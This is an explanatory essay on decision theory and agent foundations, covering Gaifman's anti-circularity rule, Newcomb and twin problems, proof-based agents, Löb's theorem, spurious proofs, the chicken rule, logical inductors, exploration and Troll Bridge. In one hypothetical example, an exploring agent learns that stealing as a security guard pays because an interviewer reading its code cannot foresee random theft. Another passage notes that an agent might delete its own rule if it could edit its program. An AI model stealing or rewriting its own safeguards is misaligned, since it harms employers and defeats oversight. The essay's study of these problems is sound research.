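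People seem to predict decisions they haven't made, such as whether they will accept a job. Gaifman describes them as having handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits they know. He treats coin tosses the same way, because the agent chose to toss the coin and then only carries out that choice. He also lets an agent listen to a friend who knows its preferences, calculates faster and announces the result, because the agent chose when it settled on a criterion and the friend only finished the arithmetic. These distinctions protect AC from counterexamples but make it hard to test, since a defender can say that any successful self-prediction wasn't about a choice.

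AC may not prevent every loop. In an ancient paradox, a crocodile seizes a child and promises to return it if and only if the parents correctly predict what the crocodile will do. If they predict that it will eat the child, it can't keep its promise, because eating the child would make them right and returning the child would make them wrong. *What Logic And Game Theory Says About The Crocodile Paradox* (Spalding, 2025) describes a paper in which the philosopher Stamatios Gerogiorgakis treats this as a game and concludes that the parents have no stable rational choice. Their reasons need only mention what they say and what the crocodile does, so AC doesn't require them to discard any. But the problem may be the promise itself, which nobody could be sure of keeping.

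### From reasons to prior probabilities

A correlation can give an agent information about its choice indirectly. Gaifman calls an event a given-world event if, in the agent's own judgement, its choice has no bearing on it. An agent can have probabilities for such events without considering what it will do. His second rule, AC\*, forbids it to use them to estimate its choice. His third, AC#, states the resulting constraint on the agent's prior probabilities, the ones it starts with before taking in evidence. If X is an act and Y is a given-world event, then

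P(Y | X) = P(Y).

Unlike Spohn's ban, AC# allows the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts. Gaifman considers these probabilities harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation. They usually don't, because one can change them while leaving every probability conditional on an act the same. He is more worried about correlations between acts and given-world events, which persist through all such changes.

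To show that these correlations violate AC, he derives a bound on the act's own probability. The probability of X is the sum of two parts:

P(X) = P(X & Y) + P(X & not-Y) ≤ P(Y | X) + P(not-Y).

The inequality holds because P(X & Y) equals P(Y | X) · P(X), which can't be more than P(Y | X), and P(X & not-Y) can't be more than P(not-Y). Since P(not-Y) = 1 − P(Y), this gives an upper bound on P(X). The same argument with not-X in place of X gives a lower bound, and together they say

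P(Y) − P(Y | not-X) ≤ P(X) ≤ 1 − [P(Y) − P(Y | X)].

If X makes Y more likely, then not-X makes Y less likely, and the lower bound on the probability of X is above 0. If X makes Y less likely, the upper bound is below 1. In the smoking lesion problem, the probability of the lesion is 0.2 overall and 0.08 for abstainers, so the agent's probability of smoking is at least 0.12. The agent has therefore learned something about its choice from facts that it thinks its choice does not affect.

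This is the weakest step in the argument. An evidential agent that abstains because of the lesion uses the probability of the lesion given smoking, not the probability that it will smoke. By Gaifman's own standard, an act probability is harmless if the agent doesn't use it in deliberating. Bounds can also come from logic alone. As Hájek points out, someone who is 90 per cent sure of going somewhere on holiday can't be more than 90 per cent sure of going to Italy. AC# permits this bound, since going on holiday isn't a given-world event for someone deciding whether to go to Italy.

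Gaifman also says that AC# is in a way self-evident, because an act that has no bearing on Y can't change the probability of Y. That is true if "bearing" includes being evidence about Y, but then the evidential smoker will deny that the lesion is a given-world event. If "bearing" means influence, AC# rules out that smoker's reasoning but is no longer self-evident.

For Eve, Cassandra's reliability is a given-world event, because lending or refusing affects only what Eve knows about it. AC# therefore requires Eve to give it the same probability whether she lends or refuses. Ordinary priors would violate this, since they make a forecaster more credible after each success. Gaifman requires Eve's prior to make lending independent of her background knowledge B, which includes Cassandra's record and both predictions, so that P(lend | B) = P(lend). This stops Eve from using the second prediction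 to assess Cassandra while she is still deciding.

Gaifman says that the failed prediction will count in Cassandra's record later, and this may cost Eve money. Suppose the weights are her probabilities that Cassandra is reliable. While deliberating, Eve will pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Cassandra is reliable, with a refund if Eve lends. If she refuses, her probability falls to 0.7, and she will sell the ticket back for 70 cents, losing 10 cents. While deliberating, she will also sell such a ticket for 80 cents, with the sale cancelled if she refuses. If she lends and this raises her probability to 0.85, she will buy the ticket back for 85 cents, losing 5 cents. A defender of AC# could reply, as Spohn and Levi would, that bets involving one's present choice don't reveal beliefs. Without that reply, Eve would have to leave the second prediction out of the record permanently and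 ignore evidence that everyone else can use.

Hájek uses an idea from Gaifman's 1988 work to find another conflict. An agent treats someone as an expert if, on learning that the expert gives X probability p, it gives X probability p too. If Cassandra is an expert on people and gives probability 0.9 to Eve's lending, Eve should adopt that figure. Hájek raises this against the ban on act probabilities, but it applies equally to Gaifman's independence condition for Eve. Gaifman has to say that Eve can treat someone as an expert on everyone's behaviour except her own present choice.

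### Twins in the prisoner's dilemma

In Gaifman's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 11 and the other gets 0. Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate because they face the same problem and so will choose alike, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Gaifman rejects this argument because it assumes that the player's own choice is rational, and so refers to the act of choosing. The argument also undermines itself, because a player who concludes that the other will cooperate does better to defect. Gaifman makes the same objection to the argument that twins should cooperate because they reason alike.

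He would accept an argument from facts that make matching acts likely without referring to the players' reasons. Write C₁ and D₁ for the first player's cooperating and defecting, and C₂ and D₂ for the second player's. Let e be what each gets when both cooperate and d what each gets when both defect. Cooperating has the higher conditional expectation for the first player if

P(C₂ | C₁) + P(D₂ | D₁) > 1 + d/e.

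The average of these two probabilities must exceed 0.55 when the payoffs are 10 and 1, but only 0.5005 when they are 1,000 and 1. David Lewis thought that even a mild similarity between the players would be enough to exceed the lower threshold.

Gaifman replies that the players' similarity doesn't make their acts dependent. Two identical coins, tossed in separate rooms, land heads equally often in the long run, but the result of one toss doesn't help us predict the other. An average of 0.5005 implies a correlation of 0.001, which he thinks would take very strong evidence to establish. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n after n rounds, so two players would need about four million rounds for a correlation of 0.001 to be twice the error.

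But coins are a poor model of people who reason. If you enter the same sum into two calculators of the same make, they show the same answer, and someone who doesn't know the answer can learn what one shows by looking at the other. Twins who reason from the same facts seem more like the calculators. Gaifman could still say that a twin who relies on this is reasoning in a circle, but AC would be his only argument for that.

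### Newcomb's problem and what counts as given

Gaifman removes the predictor from Newcomb's problem because using a prediction of a choice as a reason for making that choice is already circular. In his version, Eve chooses between two options without knowing whether a past event E happened. The first option pays 1,000 if E happened and 0 if it didn't, and the second pays 1 more in either case. Over many rounds, played by Eve and others, E has nearly always happened when the player took the first option and hardly ever when the player took the second.

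If E is a given-world event, AC# requires Eve to treat it as independent of her choice no matter how long the record is, and she should take the second option. *Decision theory*, an essay on causal graphs, describes the same effect in models that treat an agent's act as uncorrelated with everything else in the graph.

Causation usually settles what a choice bears on, but Gaifman concedes that it may not be enough here. Players can get the large prize by taking the first option, and he thinks an agent who can do this has a choice about whether to get it. So he decides E isn't a given-world event, even though it lies in the past, and he recommends the first option. Lewis had said it wasn't his fault if people who reasoned as he did found the box empty. Gaifman likens him to someone who sees a coin land tails 90 times out of 100 and keeps betting at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical.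 Gaifman predicts that if people could really play such a game for $10,000, with an extra $10 for taking both boxes, he would soon switch to one box, and he suspects Lewis would too.

The comparison is unfair to Lewis. The gambler refuses to use the record to predict what the coin will do, whereas a causal theorist can accept that people who take both boxes nearly always find one empty. The causal theorist denies only that taking one box would have put the money in the empty one.

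Once causation no longer settles which events are given, AC# needs another test, and Gaifman doesn't supply one. In the smoking lesion problem, the correlation between smoking and the lesion would also persist over any number of observations. If that is enough for smoking to bear on the lesion, AC# doesn't apply, and the evidential agent doesn't smoke. Newcomb's problem may differ in that people can take one box for the sake of the money and still find it there, whereas people who gave up smoking hoping not to have the lesion would presumably have it as often as anyone else. But to use this test, an agent would need evidence about people who choose for that reason, and figures for typical smokers don't provide it.

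### What the rule does for the five and the ten

In the five-and-ten problem, AC# has the same effect as the independence condition Price proposed in 1993. It corrects the cosmic-ray agent but not the forgery agent, which already thinks the ten is worthless whichever bill it takes.

Suppose another agent thinks that the $10 bill is good if it takes the $5 bill and worthless if it takes the $10 bill. Its choice has no bearing on whether the $10 bill is good, so AC# requires the probability that the bill is good to be the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent then takes the $10 bill only if that probability is above one half, and AC# doesn't determine the probability.

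What AC# rules out also depends on how the agent describes its situation. "The ten is worth $10 to anyone who takes it" is a rule about payoffs that holds or fails regardless of the choice, so it can count as a given-world event. "I get $10" is an outcome, which the choice affects. If an agent has probabilities only for its acts and for how much money it gets, it can be certain of getting nothing from the ten without violating AC#. Extending the constraint to outcomes would make it far too strong, because acts do affect their outcomes.

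Gaifman assumes that every act has positive probability. If X, taking the ten, has probability zero, the independence condition P(X & Y) = P(X) · P(Y) becomes 0 = 0 for every Y and excludes nothing. Someone who took conditional probabilities as basic could still require P(Y | X) = P(Y).

AC seems to block the argument from "I always pick the larger sum" to "if I picked the five, it would be the larger sum", because that argument refers essentially to the agent's own choosing. But Gaifman says that an agent that has settled on a criterion has already chosen, and that working out what the criterion selects is only computation. An agent that always takes the larger sum by rule fits that description, so it isn't clear that AC forbids such an agent from reasoning about what it will pick.

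## 2009 to 2016: agents that can prove facts about their own actions, and rules that keep every action possible

Gaifman's principle lets an agent work out what a fixed criterion selects, and a computer program that makes choices is such a criterion. From 2009 on, a loose group of researchers, many connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, studied agents that are programs and can read their own source code. Such an agent may be able to prove that it will take the $5 bill. Taking the $10 bill is then logically impossible, but the agent still has to compare the two options.

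The researchers wanted agents to have this much self-knowledge so that they could reason about copies of themselves and predictors of their choices. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent considers each policy, supposes that its own algorithm follows it, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. If Newcomb's predictor works by running the agent's program, supposing that the program returns "one box" settles both the choice and the prediction.

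### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev turned Dai's idea into a precise model for a world without chance, as Benson-Tilsen (2014) recounts in *UDT with Known Search Order*. The agent is a program A, and its world is a program U that runs A and returns a utility. For each act a, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

A = a → U = u,

which reads "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". It then takes the act with the highest proven u. The proofs are in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because one can code statements about programs as statements about numbers.

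*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) applies this to Newcomb's problem. Its world program runs the agent's program, A, once to fill the opaque box and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Without knowing how A works, one can prove from the world program that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The model uses the arrow, which is true whenever its first half is false, because the agent is meant to find its copies in the world by logic, without being given a list of them. A simpler method would be to replace A in the world program with a program that always returns a and see what happens. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct answers in simple worlds, but it requires knowing where all the copies are.

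### Löb's theorem

For a given formal theory, □S means "S is provable in the theory". Martin Löb published Löb's theorem in 1955: if the theory proves □S → S, then it proves S.

According to the theorem, a theory can prove □S → S only for sentences S that it already proves, even though □S → S just expresses confidence in the theory's own proofs. If S is "0 = 1", then □S → S amounts to the claim that the theory never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. So a theory that could prove its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

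The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is provable, then S".

1. Suppose C is provable. Then □C → S is provable too, because it is equivalent to C.
2. If C is provable, so is □C, because the theory can check its own proofs.
3. From steps 1 and 2, S is provable. The theory can follow this reasoning, so it proves □C → □S.
4. By assumption the theory proves □S → S, so it proves □C → S.
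5. But □C → S is equivalent to C, so the theory has now proved C, and by step 2 it proves □C.
6. From steps 4 and 5, it proves S.

Gaifman thought that "What I am saying now is true" has no content. By contrast, a sentence that asserts only its own provability is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

### How a sound agent proves its way to the five

Demski and Garrabrant use an agent that chooses between $5 and $10, and a world program that pays it the amount it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

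1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent, searching long enough, finds a proof that the five is better, so it takes the five.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets $0" has a false first half and is therefore true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 only describe how two short programs run, so the theory can carry them out. It proves □P → P.
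7. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Only step 1 is a supposition, and Löb's theorem removes it. (An agent with a limit on its search needs a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length, and a generous enough limit.)

Nothing in this proof is false. The theory also proves, from the world program, that the agent gets $10 if it takes the ten. This is consistent with the claim that it gets $0 if it takes the ten, because the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious because the $0 claim has nothing to do with the payoff the world program assigns to taking the ten. The claim holds only because the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five because of the claim. Unlike the agent that believes the $10 bill is a forgery, this one has no false belief to correct, and more thinking won't help it.

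Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and gives a concrete case. The agent receives a proof from a helper program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. The helper searches for a proof that the $5 act is best. If such a proof exists, the helper will pass it to the agent, the agent will take the $5 act, and the claim will be true, since the act not taken can have any value. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Because the proof is valid, requiring the agent to believe only what it can validly prove would not protect it.

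Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a December 2013 workshop note that builds on work by Slepnev, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, traces the problem to comparing acts. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an act only after proving that if it takes that act, it will achieve a goal, such as getting at least $7. The "if" part of any claim it acts on is true, because it takes the act, and it never needs a claim about an act it doesn't take. Maximisers do need such claims, as do agents that abandon a default act only for something provably better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is of this second kind, with taking the ten as its default.

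### The order of the search

The agent in that example took the five partly because it was written to do so if it found the relevant proof, and to take the ten otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for proofs about both acts, shortest first, and takes whichever act the proofs show to be better. This agent takes the ten because the direct proofs are very short.

This safety is fragile. Slepnev points out that adding a long, pointless computation to the part of the world program that pays the $10 lengthens the genuine proof about taking the $10, which has to work through the computation. The spurious proof can ignore the computation and stays about as short as before. If that part of the program returns $0 instead of $10, the agent may take the right action because of a spurious proof.

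A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed discarding a conditional when the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its first half is false. A reply objected that one can rig a formal theory to make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on details of the theory that have nothing to do with the choice. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a later idea of Scott Garrabrant's that also relied on the length of proofs.

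Benson-Tilsen shows exactly how search order matters. In his model, the agent has a list of possible payoffs for each act. It goes down each list, asking an oracle whether the theory proves that the act yields that payoff, and records the first payoff that gets a "yes". The oracle is an imaginary device that always answers correctly, so the search never runs out of time. Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. If the theory proved that the agent won't take the ten, it would also prove every claim about what taking the ten yields. The agent would then record 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, and take the five. So if the theory proves that the agent won't take the ten, the agent won't take it, and by Löb's theorem the theory does prove that the agent won't take the ten.

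The argument works because the agent knows its own search order. Otherwise, it couldn't get from "a proof of 0 exists" to "I will find the proof of 0 before any other". If the same steps were always available, the agent could also use them to prove that it takes the ten, and its theory would be inconsistent.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy adds a first step to the agent's program. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its theory proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. In a comment on Slepnev's 2011 post, Nesov states the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." The rule is usually called playing chicken with the universe.

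Suppose the theory proved that taking the ten yields $0. It also proves, from the world program, that taking the ten yields $10. Together these imply that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the theory would prove that too. The agent's first step would then make it take the ten, and the theory would have proved something false. If the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen. So the first step never forces an act, no act has two provable payoffs, and the agent takes the ten.

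The chicken rule governs what the agent does, but it works by restricting what the agent can come to believe. Nesov's agent uses it to prevent itself from becoming certain that it won't take a given option. Levi also wanted every option to remain possible, but he achieved this by no longer counting an act as an option once the agent is certain not to take it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, within his model, only two kinds of search order guarantee the best act whatever the payoffs are. The first starts every list with a symbol that counts as higher than any real payoff. This makes the agent play chicken: if it could prove that it won't take some act, it would record the symbol for that act and take an act it had proved it won't take. The second starts every list with the highest possible payoff. If some lists start lower, the agent never takes the act whose list starts lowest when another act's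 actual payoff is higher than that list's first entry, however high the untaken act's payoff would be.

A maximiser can therefore get the rule's protection without a separate first step. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the current outcome. A proof that it won't take some act would make that act appear to lead to the best outcome, so the procedure would take it.

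The guarantee has conditions. Some acts may have no provable payoff, and Slepnev doesn't want to call his agent optimal in such worlds, which often arise in games between players with different payoffs. The agent also can't prove within its own theory that the rule works, because it would have to prove that certain claims have no proof. That would prove the theory consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. According to Troll Bridge, a later argument, the rule creates a new misleading conditional here. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could edit its program.

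### What the rule leaves undefined

The chicken rule prevents one kind of contradiction but does not define counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this gap with a program that always returns Low, in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose someone runs the best-to-worst procedure on that program to find out what its best option would have been. Because the program provably never returns Med, "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3" is also provable, so the procedure may identify Med as the best option.

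The same procedure gives the right answer when it is run on itself, because it would return Med and refute the proof. Its success depends on being able to act against the prediction. It contains no general account of what would have happened if a program had returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether that question makes sense for a program this simple, and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

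An agent with an oracle can't get round the chicken rule through facts that merely go along with its choice. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before taking the bill with that number. If it can prove that it will picture a five, and that it pictures only a ten before taking the ten, then taking the ten implies a contradiction and so any payoff at all. But the two facts together also prove that it won't take the ten, so the chicken rule applies. An agent with limited time may prove an absurd payoff without finding the proof that it won't take the ten. It should therefore spend longer looking for proofs that it won't take an act than looking for proofs about payoffs.

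### From impossible acts to improbable ones

Most agents are uncertain about their surroundings, and even an agent that knows its source code can't be sure that its hardware works. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that such uncertainty helps much, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual spurious proof for the case where it does.

For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any act that has probability zero. This removes the 0/0 from evidential decision theory, but Benson-Tilsen warns that the result may be very weak. In a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues developed for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, the rule may only raise an act's probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

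A stronger rule makes the agent take any act to which it assigns a probability below 0.01. If it gives the ten a probability of 0.005, it takes the ten, so its prediction was badly wrong. If it is instead certain of taking the ten, the probability of the five falls below 0.01 and it takes the five. To avoid these errors, it must give both acts a probability of at least 0.01. But a coherent agent is certain of every logical truth, including what its own program returns. If it also knows its own probabilities, it can't both follow this rule and have correct beliefs. To do both, it needs either a source of randomness or a way of being uncertain about logic.

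A positive probability doesn't by itself correct a misleading conditional, as Soares and Fallenstein point out. The cosmic-ray agent, which otherwise takes the ten only when damaged, shows how much probability would be enough. Let the chance of damage be 1 per cent, and let a sound agent take the ten at random with probability e. Money is worth nothing to a damaged agent, so

E(money's worth | ten) = 10 × 0.99e / (0.01 + 0.99e).

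With e = 0.005 this is $3.31, so the agent still prefers the five. With e = 0.05 it is $8.32, so the agent switches to the ten. It does so only when the random takings are more common than the accidents.

### Random exploration

An agent can also learn what its acts do by taking them at random. Computer scientists call this epsilon-exploration when the agent takes a random act with some small fixed probability ε. If the forgery agent does this in 1 round out of 100, then in 1,000 rounds it takes the ten about ten times, gets $10 each time, and changes its mind. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent can learn realistic expectations this way if it plays similar games often enough and its prior doesn't exclude the truth.

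The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it knows that a round is ordinary, it can treat taking the ten in an ordinary round as a separate act that it never takes. The expectation of that act is again 0/0, and experience from exploratory rounds need not affect it. Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend exploring by a form of the threshold rule, in which an agent that is too sure that it will take one act takes a different one.

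Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a suitable theory of logical uncertainty in 2016. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them each day as a separate process lists more theorems. Each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no imaginary trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

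A logical inductor's prices obey the probability axioms in the limit, but they needn't on any given day. The inductor may be unsure what a long computation will return, even if the answer follows from things it knows. An agent that uses a logical inductor can therefore read its own source code and still be uncertain what it will do. But if it always takes the five, the traders will bet on that pattern, and the price of "I take the ten" will fall towards zero.

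Suppose the agent plays the same game repeatedly, and the inductor's probability that the ten pays $10, given that the agent takes it, is 0.1. A trader can buy conditional tickets at 10 cents each, as in the Dutch book argument. If the agent never takes the ten, every ticket is refunded, so the price can stay wrong forever. If the agent takes the ten at random in 1 round out of 100, about 100 tickets pay out in 10,000 rounds, at a profit of 90 cents each. The profit would grow without limit, so a logical inductor can't keep offering that price.

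The same market can supply the randomness. Suppose the agent prefers the five but takes the ten whenever the price of "I take the ten today" is below 1 cent. If the price stayed below 1 cent, the agent would take the ten every day and buyers would make over 99 cents a ticket. If it stayed above, the agent would never take the ten and sellers would keep the price of every ticket. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a self-undermining sentence approaches the threshold. It gets so close to 1 cent that no trader can predict whether it will be above or below, and the agent takes the ten about once in 100 days.

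### When chosen and random acts have different results

Exploration provides evidence about what happens when the agent takes an act at random. Imagine a cashier who can inspect the agent's program. She honours the $10 bill if the agent chose it and swaps it for a worthless one if the agent took it at random. The agent takes whichever bill it expects to be worth more, except that in 1 round out of 100 it takes the other one.

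| In 10,000 rounds | Agent prefers the five | Agent prefers the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Times it takes the ten | 100, all random | 9,900, all chosen |
| Average payment for the ten | $0 | $10 |
| Average payment for the five | $5 | $5 |

An agent that starts out preferring the five collects more and more evidence that the ten pays nothing. Its conditional expectation is accurate, because the ten pays nothing whenever this agent takes it. But that expectation doesn't help the agent decide whether to prefer the ten, even though preferring it would double the agent's usual income. An agent that starts out preferring the ten also collects evidence that supports its preference.

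Demski and Garrabrant give an example of the opposite error. An agent that explores applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent therefore learns from exploration that stealing is worthwhile, even though a settled policy of stealing would keep it from getting the job.

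Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor runs a copy of the agent and the two copies explore independently. Suppose each copy makes the opposite of its usual choice 1 per cent of the time. If the agent usually takes both boxes, it gets $10,000 on average when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both. If it usually takes one box, the averages are $990,000 for one and $991,000 for both. Either way, it learns to take both boxes. If the two copies shared their random numbers, it would get $1,000,000 with one box and $1,000 with two. A reply under Slepnev's post objects to random choice because it works as intended only if the copies' random numbers are correlated, which isn't very realistic. Independent exploration thus defeats the purpose of the proof-based agents, which were designed to take account of their copies.

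### Exploring disastrous acts

The forgery agent loses at most $5 when it experiments, but a pilot who has never flown downward near the ground would die the first time she tried it. If she tries it at random with probability 0.001 on each flight, the chance that she does so at least once in 1,000 flights is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

An exploration schedule that guarantees endless data about every act also guarantees that the agent takes every disastrous one, even if it explores less and less often. Suppose an agent decides independently in each round whether to explore an act, with probability 1/(n + 1) in round n. The expected number of trials in a million rounds is only about 13, but it grows without limit, and the agent is certain to take the act eventually. If the probability is instead 1/(n + 1)², the expected number of trials is about 0.64 over all time, and the agent has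 an even chance of never taking the act. It may therefore avoid a disastrous act, but it may also never try a good one.

The original chicken rule avoids this drawback because an agent with a sound theory never has to carry out the threat. The threshold version has it because the rule keeps an act's probability above a fixed level only by making the agent sometimes take the act. An agent could instead explore only when the information is worth the risk, but then it has to rely on its existing beliefs about acts it has never tried.

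## Troll Bridge: a case in which respect for logic produces a misleading conditional

An agent that follows the chicken rule can't prove that it will never have to carry out the rule's threat. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on proof-based agents, found a decision problem in which this limitation makes the agent refuse a good act. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is the standard account of the problem.

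The agent wants to cross a river. It gets 10 utility for crossing by the bridge and 0 for going through the water. But a troll will blow up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, and the agent will then get −10. What counts as a dumb reason depends on the agent. If it acts on proofs, an obvious example is a proof from an inconsistent theory.

### The problem before the troll

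The earlier version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives the agent two acts. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 if it finds a proof that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes act 2. Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 would presumably pay 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0.

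To see why, suppose that the agent takes act 1 and doesn't get 0. Then arithmetic is consistent, and the agent must have found a proof that act 1 pays 10. Arithmetic can prove that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes act 1 and gets 10, and hence the supposition. A consistent theory can't refute something it proves, so adding the supposition to arithmetic would leave it consistent. This argument can be carried out in arithmetic with the supposition added, so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so arithmetic refutes the supposition.

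The agent takes act 2. Arithmetic can't prove that the agent doesn't take act 1, but only because it can't prove its own consistency. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that act 1 pays 10, so the agent would take act 1 and get 0.

The target was Scott Garrabrant's idea that one can recognise the real consequences of an act by how short their proofs are. Suppose the agent looks only at proofs up to length n. The proof that act 1 pays 0 then grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Arithmetic can also prove that act 1 pays 10, simply by running the agent and seeing that it takes act 2, but every such proof is longer than n. The short proof is therefore the misleading one. (Demski thinks the troll was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's idea, but isn't sure.)

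### The proof for an agent that acts on proofs

Demski's first agent checks the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and takes the first act that provably leads to the payoff it is checking. If it finds no such proof for 10 or 0, it stays off the bridge. Searching in this order protects an agent from the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent.

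Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so only after finding a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
3. Either proof contradicts S about the payoff of crossing, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. The chicken rule enters here. If arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross, it also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the first half is false. The agent crosses when it finds a proof of that sentence, and arithmetic can work this out too. So arithmetic proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't.
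5. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that S is true if it is provable. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S.

The agent can also prove that staying pays 0, so it stays. (Demski supposes first that the agent crosses, and applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter points out that this isn't valid in general. Supposing first that S is provable avoids the problem.)

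Demski objects to this agent's reason for not crossing. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it has proved that the bridge would blow up. It also seems to treat the consistency of arithmetic as something it controls by choosing whether to cross. He doesn't fault the decision itself, because the agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe.

### An agent that can take risks

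An agent that uses probabilities should be able to do better, because it can cross if it judges that its logic is probably sound, even though it can't be sure. Demski's second agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. It crosses if its probability of crossing is zero and stays if its probability of staying is zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation, or stays if the two expectations are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because its probability of crossing was zero.

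1. Suppose S is provable. The agent then gives S probability 1.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. If its probability of crossing was above zero, its conditional expectation of crossing was −10. Staying provably pays 0, so it didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. The only remaining explanation is the chicken rule, so its probability of crossing was zero.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
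5. So S is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem S is provable.

The agent is now certain that it would lose 10 by crossing, so it stays. Neither its initial confidence in its own logic nor the size of the loss makes a difference. With a loss of only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk would cross if it put its chance of gaining 10 above about one in ten million. Demski's agent would still stay, because it thinks it has no chance of gaining 10.

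This looks like a plain mistake. The troll leaves the bridge alone if the agent crosses because it expects to gain, so an agent that expected 10 from crossing would get 10.

The proof assumes that the agent knows every logical truth, which no real agent does. Demski says it is enough for the agent to believe the proofs it finds and to find this one eventually. A commenter pointed out that an agent that hasn't yet found a proof of S might cross because it expects to gain, so the existence of a proof doesn't guarantee an explosion. One could read "provable" as "provable within the agent's search", but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a limited search, which finds only finitely many proofs. Demski accepts this reading and refers to Andrew Critch's bounded version of the theorem. He grants that it needs further assumptions, since a limited search won't always find the right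 proof.

### Crossing at random

Making the agent cross at random now and then won't show it that the bridge is safe. Demski's troll blows up the bridge on those crossings too, since the agent's reason for crossing isn't that it is a good idea.

Suppose the agent explores in 2 per cent of rounds and tosses a coin in those rounds to decide whether to cross. If it otherwise likes crossing, then in 10,000 rounds it crosses about 9,800 times by choice and 100 times at random, and its average payoff from crossing is

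(9,800 × 10 − 100 × 10) / 9,900 ≈ 9.80.

If the agent otherwise prefers to stay, it crosses only on the 100 random occasions, and the average result of crossing is −10. An agent that learns only from results will see its initial attitude confirmed, whether optimistic or pessimistic, so one that starts out optimistic keeps crossing. The same happened with the cashier who honours a $10 bill only if the agent chose it.

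An agent that also believes proofs can't stay optimistic about crossing. If it had a proof that crossing in some round leads to −10, it would cross in that round only at random or because of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing would indeed lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

Demski claims that this also happens to an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross successfully for years, collecting 10 nearly every time, and then one day find the proof and stop. This would be the most alarming version of the result, because a long record of success would not keep the agent crossing. Demski leaves out the argument for this case, saying it is more complicated.

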